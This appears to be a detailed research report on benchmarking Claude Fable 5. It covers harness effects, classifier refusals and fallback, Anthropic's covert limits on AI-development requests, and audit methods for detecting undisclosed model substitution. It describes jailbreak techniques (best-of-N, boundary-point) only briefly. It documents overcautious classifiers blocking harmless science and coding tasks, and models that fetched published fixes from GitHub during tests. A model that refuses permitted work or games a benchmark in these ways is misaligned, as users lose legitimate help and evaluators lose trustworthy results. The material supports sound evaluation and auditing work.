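Endor ran each task only once per harness. Two separate samples of 200 tasks could easily differ by chance by up to about nine points in working patches and eight in secure ones, so the observed gaps of 12.8 and 10 points are probably real. It is less certain that the harness caused all of the difference, because Cursor was serving a mixture of "thinking" and "no-thinking" versions of Fable 5 during the test. In Claude Code, 15 attempts ran past Endor's 40-minute limit, and 11 of those failed the functional tests. If all 11 had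 passed, Claude Code's score for working patches would have risen by five or six points, less than half of the 12.8-point gap.

Kapoor and colleagues offer broader evidence from 21,730 attempts, in which they varied the harness across nine models and nine benchmarks. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a harness built for programming beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On the web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI models in the other, so a group can't correct for a weaker harness by adding a fixed number of points.

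These comparisons don't show how much of each difference would have appeared from rerunning the same harness. Liu and Han measured this by running seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) and repeating some runs unchanged. On the larger of their two sets of SWE-bench tasks, eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model they compared, scored between 93.1% and 95.1% in all three. Changing the harness altered the outcome of about as many tasks as a rerun did.

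One exception was a Qwen model that scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode didn't continue answers that reached the output limit. Another was a DeepSeek model that scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, so this result is less secure than its size suggests. Settings can also matter more than the choice of harness. With web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so a lab that allowed access and an outsider who blocked it would be running very different tests.

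Researchers disagree about whether the harness matters more than the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that it often does when models are similarly capable and tasks are long. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion across a range of benchmarks, where the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses.

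Both can be right, because the comparison depends on which models and harnesses a study includes. Adding a weak model widens the spread between models, and adding a crude harness widens the spread between harnesses. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, also found that stronger models were less sensitive to the harness on one measure of success, but not when it counted only tasks completed perfectly. A replication compares one model with itself, so which effect is larger in general matters little. Even a 5-point difference between harnesses is bigger than many of the exaggerations the group might be looking for.

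Safety results can also depend on the harness. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking conduct rules. When the harness included a reviewer, one Qwen model followed them in 93.6% of cases, the best result of the four. When the model had to search to find the rules, it followed them in 82.1% of cases, the worst result. Each figure comes from only 156 cases, so the ranking is uncertain, but chance would not readily explain a drop this large.

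### Who runs into which barrier

Price is the first limit for a student or a small group without a grant. Running 50 tasks from the worked example once each on Fable 5.2, without caching, costs about $560. The resulting interval is plus or minus 11 points, which is narrow enough to reveal a large exaggeration but not a modest one. They can't avoid the cost by running an outside harness on a cheap subscription, because Anthropic normally requires API payment for that.

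Rate limits and spending caps mainly affect groups that can pay for a replication but don't have an established account. The replication in the worked example takes only hours for an established customer in the top tier. The limits matter most in the first days after a release, when public interest is greatest. A group that expects to test new models can prepare by building up a payment history and asking for higher limits in advance.

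An undisclosed harness is an obstacle even for a group with unlimited access. The group could run the test a hundred times and know its own score almost exactly, but it still couldn't tell how much of the gap between that score and the published one came from the harness. That gap can be large. Zhang and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, an open-source harness, and 72–75% in xAI's own. An outsider with only the first figure would have had no good grounds for accusing xAI of inflating the second.

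Labs can remove this obstacle without publishing all their code. Claude Code is closed-source, but Liu and Han could test it because anyone can run it, and they recorded which versions they used. A lab that reports a score from a product like this needs to give the version and the settings, including time limits, web access and how much reasoning it allowed the model. If the lab used an internal harness, it has to release that harness or describe it in enough detail for others to rebuild it.

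## What happened when outsiders benchmarked Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and outside groups began publishing benchmark results the same day. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations could use with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Everyone else got Fable 5, whose classifiers intercept requests on several subjects. Most evaluators therefore had to test the underlying model together with its classifiers and, on some tasks, an older model that answered in its place.

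### What happened to a flagged request

At launch, the fallback model for requests that Fable 5 refused was Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that in Claude Code, where fallback was automatic, the switch appeared only in a separate log event. An evaluator who saved only the answers would therefore have attributed some of Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. Most evaluators used the API, where they could either count a refusal as a failure or enable fallback. Neither method accounts for the hidden limits that Anthropic placed on some requests about AI development.

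According to UK AISI's documentation for Inspect, fallback works only on Anthropic's own API, and not through the big cloud providers or in batch mode. A group that submits its questions in batches to halve its bill must therefore accept the refusals or send the refused questions to another model itself.

### What the evaluators found

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, had access to Fable 5 before the launch. It enabled fallback and published a single blended score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. That put Fable 5 first, about five points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks, mostly scientific questions. Artificial Analysis separately reported fallback rates of 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, and 2% on GDPval-AA, which consists of office work.

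Fallback on this scale probably didn't decide the ranking. Fable 5's blended score on Humanity's Last Exam was 53%, more than seven points above Opus 4.8's score. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the flagged questions as on the rest of the test, it contributed about four of the 53 points. Counting those questions as failures would leave Fable 5 with about 49%, still ahead of Opus 4.8.

Vals AI tests models on work such as law, finance and coding. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the API refused biology and cybersecurity requests so often that the company ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The Batch reports that Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. The company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%,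 presumably because few of its tasks touch on the restricted subjects.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in specialist software, triggered the classifiers more often than the Intelligence Index did. It ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and reported that the model refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. It used the logs to identify the "untouched" tasks, which Fable 5 had done alone. On these, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Where Opus 4.8 had taken over, the pass rate was 17.6%.

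Fable 5's composite pass rate was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5. With 35% of tasks diverted, the two Fable 5 rates would average about 21%, so the evaluators may have counted refused tasks and diverted tasks differently. BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* puts the full benchmark at 1,490 tasks. Even if the evaluators had run all of them, the one-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on untouched tasks could easily be due to chance.

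Long tasks are more likely to trigger a classifier because each one involves many requests. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, a single question has a 1% chance of being flagged, but a task that takes thirty requests has a 26% chance of being flagged at least once. This may help explain why Anthropic reported fallback in fewer than 5% of its customers' sessions while some evaluators saw it much more often. Benchmarks also contain far more graduate-level science than ordinary use does.

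On ProgramBench, a programming test, the classifiers flagged all 200 tasks. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that Fable 5 still came top because the ranking credited it with the fallback model's answers. The result therefore doesn't measure Fable 5's programming ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists the scores Anthropic published for Mythos 5, the unrestricted model, as 84–93%, compared with 79–88% for Opus 4.8. Outsiders without access to Mythos 5 couldn't check whether that improvement was real.

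### Why Endor Labs saw no refusals

Endor Labs reported no refusals on any of the 200 vulnerability-fixing tasks in its Claude Code run. This is strong evidence that the classifiers rarely intervene in that kind of task, because if they intervened in 1.5% of such tasks, the chance of seeing no interventions in 200 would be less than 5%. However, Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly every cybersecurity question.

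The most likely explanation is that the two groups asked for different things. Anthropic designed its cybersecurity classifiers to stop exploitation and other offensive work, while Endor asked the model to repair code. Some of Endor's prompts may have looked like ordinary programming. In one case, Compagna recognised that the model had memorised a fix because the model's patch cited a vulnerability number that appeared nowhere in the task or the code.

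Endor may also have missed some switches to a fallback model, because it used Claude Code, where a fallback doesn't appear in the text of the answer. Compagna inspected the conversations and found no blocks or cybersecurity flags, which makes this less likely. Checking which model produced each response would show whether it did. Either way, the word "security" in a benchmark's description doesn't reliably predict how many of its tasks the classifiers will stop. A group planning a replication would learn more from a trial run of a few dozen tasks.

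### Three scores for the same model

An evaluator can count flagged tasks as failures, include the fallback model's answers, or leave the flagged tasks out. All three methods are defensible, but they can produce very different scores. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a test of the version Anthropic released in September, gives enough detail to calculate all three scores.

On SRE Bench, one of the tests in that evaluation, fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 and its fallbacks together solved 60 tasks, or 22.9%. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of those alone, which gives it a score of 10.7% if the 195 tasks count as failures, or 41.8% (28 of 67) if they are left out.

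Fable 5's third score on GPQA Diamond, its accuracy on the questions the classifiers didn't flag, can only be narrowed to between about 89% and 100%. Fable 5 answered about 110 of the 198 questions correctly, and Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 75 others. The classifiers must have flagged at least those 75, and at most the 88 or so that Fable 5 didn't get right.

| How flagged tasks count | Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1, SRE Bench |
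|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 55.6% | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| With fallback answers included | 93.2% | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Left out | 89–100% | 86.5% | 41.8% |

A score that counts flagged tasks as failures measures what a customer gets from the API with fallback off. That is useful to a company that needs a model to answer chemistry questions, but it doesn't measure Fable 5's scientific knowledge.

The score with fallback included measures the performance people get from Anthropic's apps, or from the API with fallback on. It is the most useful of the three scores for someone choosing a product. Because it mixes two models' work, it should be reported with the share of tasks that fell back, which Artificial Analysis published.

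Excluding flagged tasks comes closest to measuring Fable 5 itself, but only on the tasks that its classifiers let through. Those tasks aren't a random sample, which creates selection bias. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 solved 42% of the tasks it did alone, compared with a 16% success rate on tasks with fallback help. The gap could be because Fable 5.1 is much better than its fallbacks or because the classifiers let the easier tasks through.

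Running other models on the same subset helps, as the evaluators did for Agents' Last Exam. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the untouched tasks and 24.0% of all tasks, so the untouched ones weren't noticeably easier for it. This comparison doesn't remove the bias, because a model's advantage over its rivals can vary by subject. Anthropic considers models of this class exceptionally strong in cybersecurity and biology. A score that leaves out those subjects may understate how capable Fable 5 is, and it doesn't measure the capabilities that safety researchers are most likely to worry about.

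When a test measures safeguards, refusals count as successes. Anthropic reports that one external partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning cyberattacks and developing exploits, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and that the model complied with none.

The cleanest way to measure the safeguards' effect would be to test the same model with and without them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* includes one such comparison. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Only Anthropic and the organisations it has approved can run that comparison.

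Anthropic itself scores interrupted tasks differently from test to test. In its launch results for Fable 5.1, two computer-use and business tests gave Fable 5 a zero on any task that its safeguards interrupted. In the other tests, Anthropic let an Opus model finish those tasks. It disclosed this in a note and acknowledged that the interventions probably lowered the scores. A group replicating the results would have to follow the rule Anthropic used for each test.

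### Private tests and the 30-day rule

When Fable 5 came out, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI models on abstract puzzles, declined to run its official tests on the model because it objected to a new data retention rule. Anthropic had previously let some business customers use its models under zero data retention, meaning it didn't store their prompts or the answers. For Fable 5, it required everyone to accept storage for at least 30 days. The June version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* ruled out zero retention on any workspace or cloud subscription from which customers could reach the model.

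When ARC Prize tests a lab's models, it sends its "semi-private" puzzles to the lab's servers. If the lab trained on the puzzles, even by accident, its next model might have memorized the answers, and a high score would no longer show that it could work them out. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* therefore requires every provider to agree to zero data retention before testing. The policy acknowledges that some leakage is still possible, so ARC Prize releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

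Compagna concluded that Fable 5 had reproduced fixes from memory in 33 of the 200 tasks in Endor's test. All the fixes had already been published, and the prompt's instructions couldn't stop the model from recalling them.

Anthropic had a good reason to store the data. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. A system that checks each request and immediately deletes it may treat them as unrelated failed attempts.

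Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Its staff can't read the conversations by default, but approved reviewers may read those that an automated system flags. The risk to ARC Prize's puzzles was therefore probably small. But ARC Prize couldn't verify the promises, and making an exception for Anthropic would have weakened a rule that ARC Prize applies to every lab. The Batch reports that other evaluators also withheld private prompts. Public benchmarks were unaffected, so for a time the easiest tests for outsiders to run on Fable 5 used the questions it was most likely to have already seen.

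### Anthropic's reasons for such broad safeguards

Anthropic built the classifiers because it believed the model could give real help to attackers. In biology, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's tests found the model could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift". Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough, partly because the models had become better at practical scientific work. Mythos 5, for example, did well at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

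Harmful and harmless requests can be hard to tell apart in these fields. For example, developing a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also says that bad actors disguise dangerous requests as ordinary research, so a classifier that let through everything resembling legitimate science would be easy to fool.

This is a good argument for restricting advanced biology, but it doesn't explain why a classifier should block basic questions about symptoms or school-level science. Anthropic said it accepted overly broad safeguards at first so that it could release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could. In August, after spending several weeks rewriting its biology classifier's rules, the company cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. More time before launch could therefore have prevented much of the early blocking. Whether a later launch with narrower safeguards would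 have been better depends on how much early access was worth to the people whose questions weren't blocked.

### What changed after June

Fable 5's safeguards first became stricter. Anthropic withdrew the model within days of its launch and restored it at the start of July with a new classifier. In over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

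Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work, ran the same benchmarks on Claude Fable 5 when it launched in June and again when it returned. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a launch score of 65.5% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a system's logs and other records, where the pass rate fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The pass rate fell by only two points on tasks that involve connecting software systems. On Mercor's separate test of work in law, banking and consulting, the model solved 243 of 480 tasks, down from 246.

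Mercor attributes the drop to the added safeguards. The pattern fits that explanation, because a general decline in the model's ability would probably have lowered scores on the other tasks too. A careful attempt to replicate the June result in July would therefore have failed, scoring more than ten points lower, even though both groups would have tested a model called Claude Fable 5 and neither would have made a mistake.

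Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, was easier to test. The 30-day rule didn't apply to it, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports official scores, published on the day of release, of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Its cybersecurity safeguards were the same as Fable 5's, except that Anthropic relaxed the rules on looking for vulnerabilities in source code. In biology it had the lighter protections of Opus 4.8. It was also nearly as good as Fable 5 at some work. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another article in The Batch, gives Opus 5 70% and Fable 5 70.5% on CursorBench, a coding test, with Opus 5 costing less than half as much per task. Researchers could use Opus 5 to study a model of similar coding ability, but not to check a claim about Fable 5 itself.

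The August change in biology helped people with everyday questions more than it helped scientists. Anthropic later specified that the 85% reduction applied to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Research questions still went to an Opus model, so the reduction would have been much smaller on a benchmark of graduate-level biology.

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic began letting the model look for vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them, and said that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Outside results give this some support. BestHub reports that 20.9% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks fell back when run with Fable 5, while Vals AI counted 23 out of 267, or 8.6%, with Fable 5.1, a drop of about 59%. However, BestHub is a weak source and the two tests may have used different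 set-ups, so the close match with Anthropic's figure could be a coincidence.

The Intelligence Index results don't show a clear trend in fallback. In June, Artificial Analysis reported fallback on 8% of tasks. For Fable 5.1, it reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one long answer can contain as many tokens as dozens of short ones.

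Some fields remained difficult to test. On SRE Bench, fallback models still helped with nearly three-quarters of the tasks. LatchBio makes software for analysing biological data, and its *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that the model still refused many harmless tasks. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In a typical case, it had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. An evaluator would pay for that unfinished work and couldn't predict the refusal from the question, because in many cases the classifier seems to have reacted to the data the model opened.

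Anthropic kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2, which it released in November. Organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply to use Mythos 5.2 instead through two verification programmes, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as recently expanded.

The retention rule has also loosened, mainly for large customers. Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses told Anthropic they found it difficult to use a model that stored their data. In September the company announced a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage, with automated checks for misuse and no review by Anthropic's staff. Until that was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The system would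 suit an evaluator with a private test set, because the questions would stay in its own storage. But Anthropic describes it as intended for organisations with privacy or regulatory obligations, so a university group that only wants to keep its questions secret may not qualify. Customers who don't qualify still have to accept the 30-day rule.

ARC Prize eventually tested Fable 5. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The entry is dated to the model's release, so it doesn't show how long the delay lasted. Since the foundation requires zero retention from every provider, Anthropic presumably agreed to it. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 still have no score on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the benchmark, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Fable 5.2 has results on all three versions, including 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3.

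## Whether outsiders can detect an undisclosed change to a model

The evaluators who tested Fable 5 when it came out on 9 June 2026 could count its visible fallbacks, but not the requests on which Anthropic had made the model less effective without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed these hidden limits in the model's system card, a 319-page report on its abilities, risks and safeguards, but left them out of the launch post's list of subjects covered by the classifiers. Critics noticed the system card passage within hours. If Anthropic had not disclosed the limits, outsiders would have had to discover them by experiment and would probably have failed.

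### The hidden limits on AI development

Willison (2026) quotes the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The limits applied to requests for help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples included building the systems for a model's initial training and designing specialised chips. The company named three ways it might weaken the answers. Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model reads it. Steering vectors are adjustments to the model's internal calculations that push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is further training that changes or adds only a small share of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

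Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could still be large. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of traffic and received all the weakened answers, the limits would have applied to 30% of their requests. Organisations that build models probably send more requests than most, so the true share may have been lower, but it could still have been high enough to ruin an experiment.

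*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash came from Anthropic's open-source critics and also from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Within two days Anthropic apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Its system card, revised on 11 June (Anthropic, 2026), applies the same visible fallback to AI development as to biology and cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) notes that the restriction itself stayed.

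### Why Anthropic hid the limits and why researchers objected

Anthropic worried that Fable 5 could help other developers build systems as risky as its own but with weaker safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models, but a contract does little to stop people who are willing to break it. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew.

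*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limits. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives.

The argument for secrecy is reasonable, because an attacker who can't tell a flagged request from an ordinary one learns much less from each attempt. UK AISI has published an attack, boundary-point jailbreaking, that repeatedly refines its prompts based on whether a classifier flags them. But secrecy would have worked less well against a rival lab whose engineers could recognise poor training code. Anthropic also didn't rely on secrecy for biology or cybersecurity, where attackers can probe the classifiers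 too. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that this uneven treatment made the measure look like a way to protect Anthropic's competitive position.

Mistakes are also harder to notice when a limit is hidden. When a classifier visibly blocks a harmless question, the user can complain and the company can correct the classifier. Under the original policy, the user would have seen only a mediocre answer. Anthropic expected few such cases, but nobody outside the company could check whether it was right.

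Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, had particular reason to worry because, like model developers, they write training code, fine-tune models and examine their internal workings. Anthropic said the limits wouldn't affect the vast majority of coding work, but a researcher fine-tuning a model for a safety experiment couldn't tell from this whether her requests would trigger them.

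Outsiders also couldn't be confident about what caused a disappointing result. The Next Web reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, alleged that Fable 5 degraded the firm's work on running models on graphics chips. The hidden limits may have been the cause, or the model may have done the work badly without them.

The hidden limits could have lent false support to one of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic says in the system card that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, remains well below the company's engineers at AI research and development. An outsider might have tried to check this by giving Fable 5 model-training tasks. If the limits had lowered the score, she could have mistaken the result for confirmation.

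### What the reversal fixed

Visible fallback resolved most objections to secrecy. A researcher can now see which requests Anthropic has diverted, report false alarms and exclude the affected answers from her results. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert wrote that he could now test Fable in his own work and know whether he was restricted. The silent manipulation had reduced his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have.

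The reversal didn't satisfy people who objected to the restriction itself. Lambert wanted academics and nonprofit researchers to have access without the safeguards, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives. One reader of Lambert's article complained that the classifier had flagged a question about why so little work had followed a 2012 paper on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). This is a single anecdote, but under the hidden policy the reader would not have known that the question had been flagged.

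Researchers also had to take Anthropic's word that no hidden limits remained, unless they could test for them.

### How a two-sample test works

Most tests for undisclosed changes come from a different dispute, over companies that host open-weight models. Some of these companies save money by serving a cheaper model than the one they advertise. A customer can't detect this by checking whether the service's answers match those from her own copy of the advertised model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, using 100 queries with random sampling turned off, and the answers never matched exactly. They attributed the mismatches to differences in software and small variations in how graphics chips calculate.

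A two-sample test compares collections of answers instead. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for language models, which works roughly like this:

1. The tester picks 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from a trusted copy of the model. These 250 answers are the reference.
2. She sends the same prompts to the live service, with the same settings, and collects another 250 answers.
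3. She measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. She averages this over pairs of reference answers (A), pairs of live answers (B), and pairs with one answer from each collection (C).
4. She calculates the gap between the two collections, A + B − 2C, which should be close to zero if they came from the same model.
5. She shuffles all 500 answers into two random groups and recalculates the gap, repeating this 1,000 times to see how large a gap chance alone produces.

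Suppose that A and B are both 30% and C is 26%. The gap is 0.30 + 0.30 − (2 × 0.26), or 0.08. Suppose also that 12 of the 1,000 shuffles give a gap at least that large. This means that if nothing had changed, such a gap would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the tester would conclude that the live service differs from the reference.

Gao and colleagues simulated quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text. With about ten answers per prompt, their test detected these changes at a median rate of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia passages.

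Researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, because a company can accidentally change a model's answers by mishandling a setting.

### Catching a change that affects only some requests

Cai and colleagues found that they could defeat this test by replacing only a fifth of a large model's answers with answers from a quantized version. The detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than the false alarm rate. Newer methods are better at detecting partial substitution.

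*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that tests a service by asking it for random digits and strings. Language models are poor at producing random output, and each model's biases serve as a fingerprint. When a service substituted another model on 30% of requests, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, among pairs of models whose biases differed enough to measure. It wrongly flagged services that had not substituted a model 1.7% of the time. IRIS also detected differences in 14 of 15 comparisons between providers hosting the same model, because the providers had quantized it differently or ran different software.

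*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method that uses a downloaded copy of the advertised model to calculate how improbable each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. The method corrects for legitimate differences in settings, which shift all the answers together, and then counts the answers that remain unusually improbable. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers replaced, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 legitimate services. Adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', detected no substitutions when the researchers calibrated them for the same range of legitimate settings.

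In one setting, though, API-TAIL missed a 10% substitution every time, even with 400 requests. The substitute was the previous release of the same model. Hidden limits like Fable 5's could be even harder to detect, because the weakened answers would come from the same release.

### Comparing a service with itself

Some methods compare a service with its own past outputs, so they don't need a separate reference. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to its most likely next tokens. In laboratory tests, this method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. On the live services, they found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they couldn't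 share details and two didn't reply.

That method works only if the API returns the probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them. Cai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's API did not return them in March 2025.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that detects changes using only a model's answers. It searches for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the answer varies even at the least random setting. A tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the same token comes back every time. Checking a service every hour would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes in 8 of the 53 services they monitored. Together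 AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

Outsiders can also compare a service with itself within a single session. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) studies resellers that may secretly reduce how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Its method, SWAP, sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once requesting high effort and once low. If the reseller gives both requests low effort, either answer is equally likely to be better, and the answer requested at high effort has only about a 0.8% chance of winning seven times in a row. A long enough run of wins therefore shows that the customer is getting the extra reasoning. In a controlled trial, SWAP wrongly cleared 3.7% of the downgraded services. Six of seven commercial resellers failed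 the test on at least one model.

### Whether these tests would have exposed Fable 5's limits

| Method | What the tester needs | Obstacle with Fable 5's original limits |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Answers from a trusted copy | The public had no copy known to be free of the limits |
| IRIS | A trusted service to sample | The same, and random digits wouldn't trigger the limits |
| API-TAIL | The model's weights | Anthropic doesn't publish them |
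| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities and an earlier record | The limits were there from launch |
| B3IT | An earlier record | The limits were there from launch |
| SWAP | Two kinds of request that an honest service treats differently | It tests reasoning effort, so it would need a new design |

The hardest problem in checking a closed model is the lack of a trusted reference to compare it with. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports tests that used the official API as the reference for judging unofficial resellers. This method can't be used to check the lab itself, because the API under suspicion would also be the reference. Mythos 5 could have served as a reference only if Anthropic had left the limits off it, and most outsiders couldn't use it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many verification methods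 assume privileged access, while outside auditors usually see only what an ordinary user sees.

Testers couldn't have detected the limits by comparing Fable 5 with its own earlier behavior, because the limits were in place from the first day. Even if Anthropic had added them later, standard test prompts might have missed them. A request to continue a Wikipedia paragraph has nothing to do with building language models, so a tester using such prompts would have been comparing the unrestricted model with itself. Fine-tuning a whole model tends to change its answers on unrelated subjects, but Anthropic could have applied the retrained weights only to flagged requests.

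Light fine-tuning is also harder to detect. In their work on log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, a common parameter-efficient method, on a small Qwen model. LoRA changed the weights hundreds or thousands of times less than full fine-tuning did over the same number of training steps.

Anthropic estimated that the limits affected 0.03% of requests. At that rate, a tester would have needed a random sample of about 10,000 ordinary requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request, and would then have had to recognise the weakened answer.

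A better approach would adapt the paired design of SWAP. The tester could describe each programming task twice, once as part of training a frontier language model and once as part of something harmless, such as forecasting the weather. If Fable 5 solved 80% of the harmless versions and the limits lowered its score on the others to 70%, she would need roughly 290 tasks, or 580 attempts, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each attempt used a million tokens, the bill at Fable 5's launch prices would be about $8,100 before any discount for caching. Anthropic's lowest standard tier caps spending at $500 a month, so the test would take 17 months in that tier.

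If the limits applied to only a fifth of the frontier versions, the average difference would shrink to two points and the test would need about 6,500 tasks. IRIS can detect partial substitution with less testing because individual answers from a different model have recognisable features, which slightly worse answers from the same model may lack.

Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that hidden limits caused it, because the frontier wording might make the task harder, or Anthropic might have trained the model to help less with such work. Anthropic could also mistake hundreds of paired requests about frontier training for an attempt to find out what triggers its classifiers.

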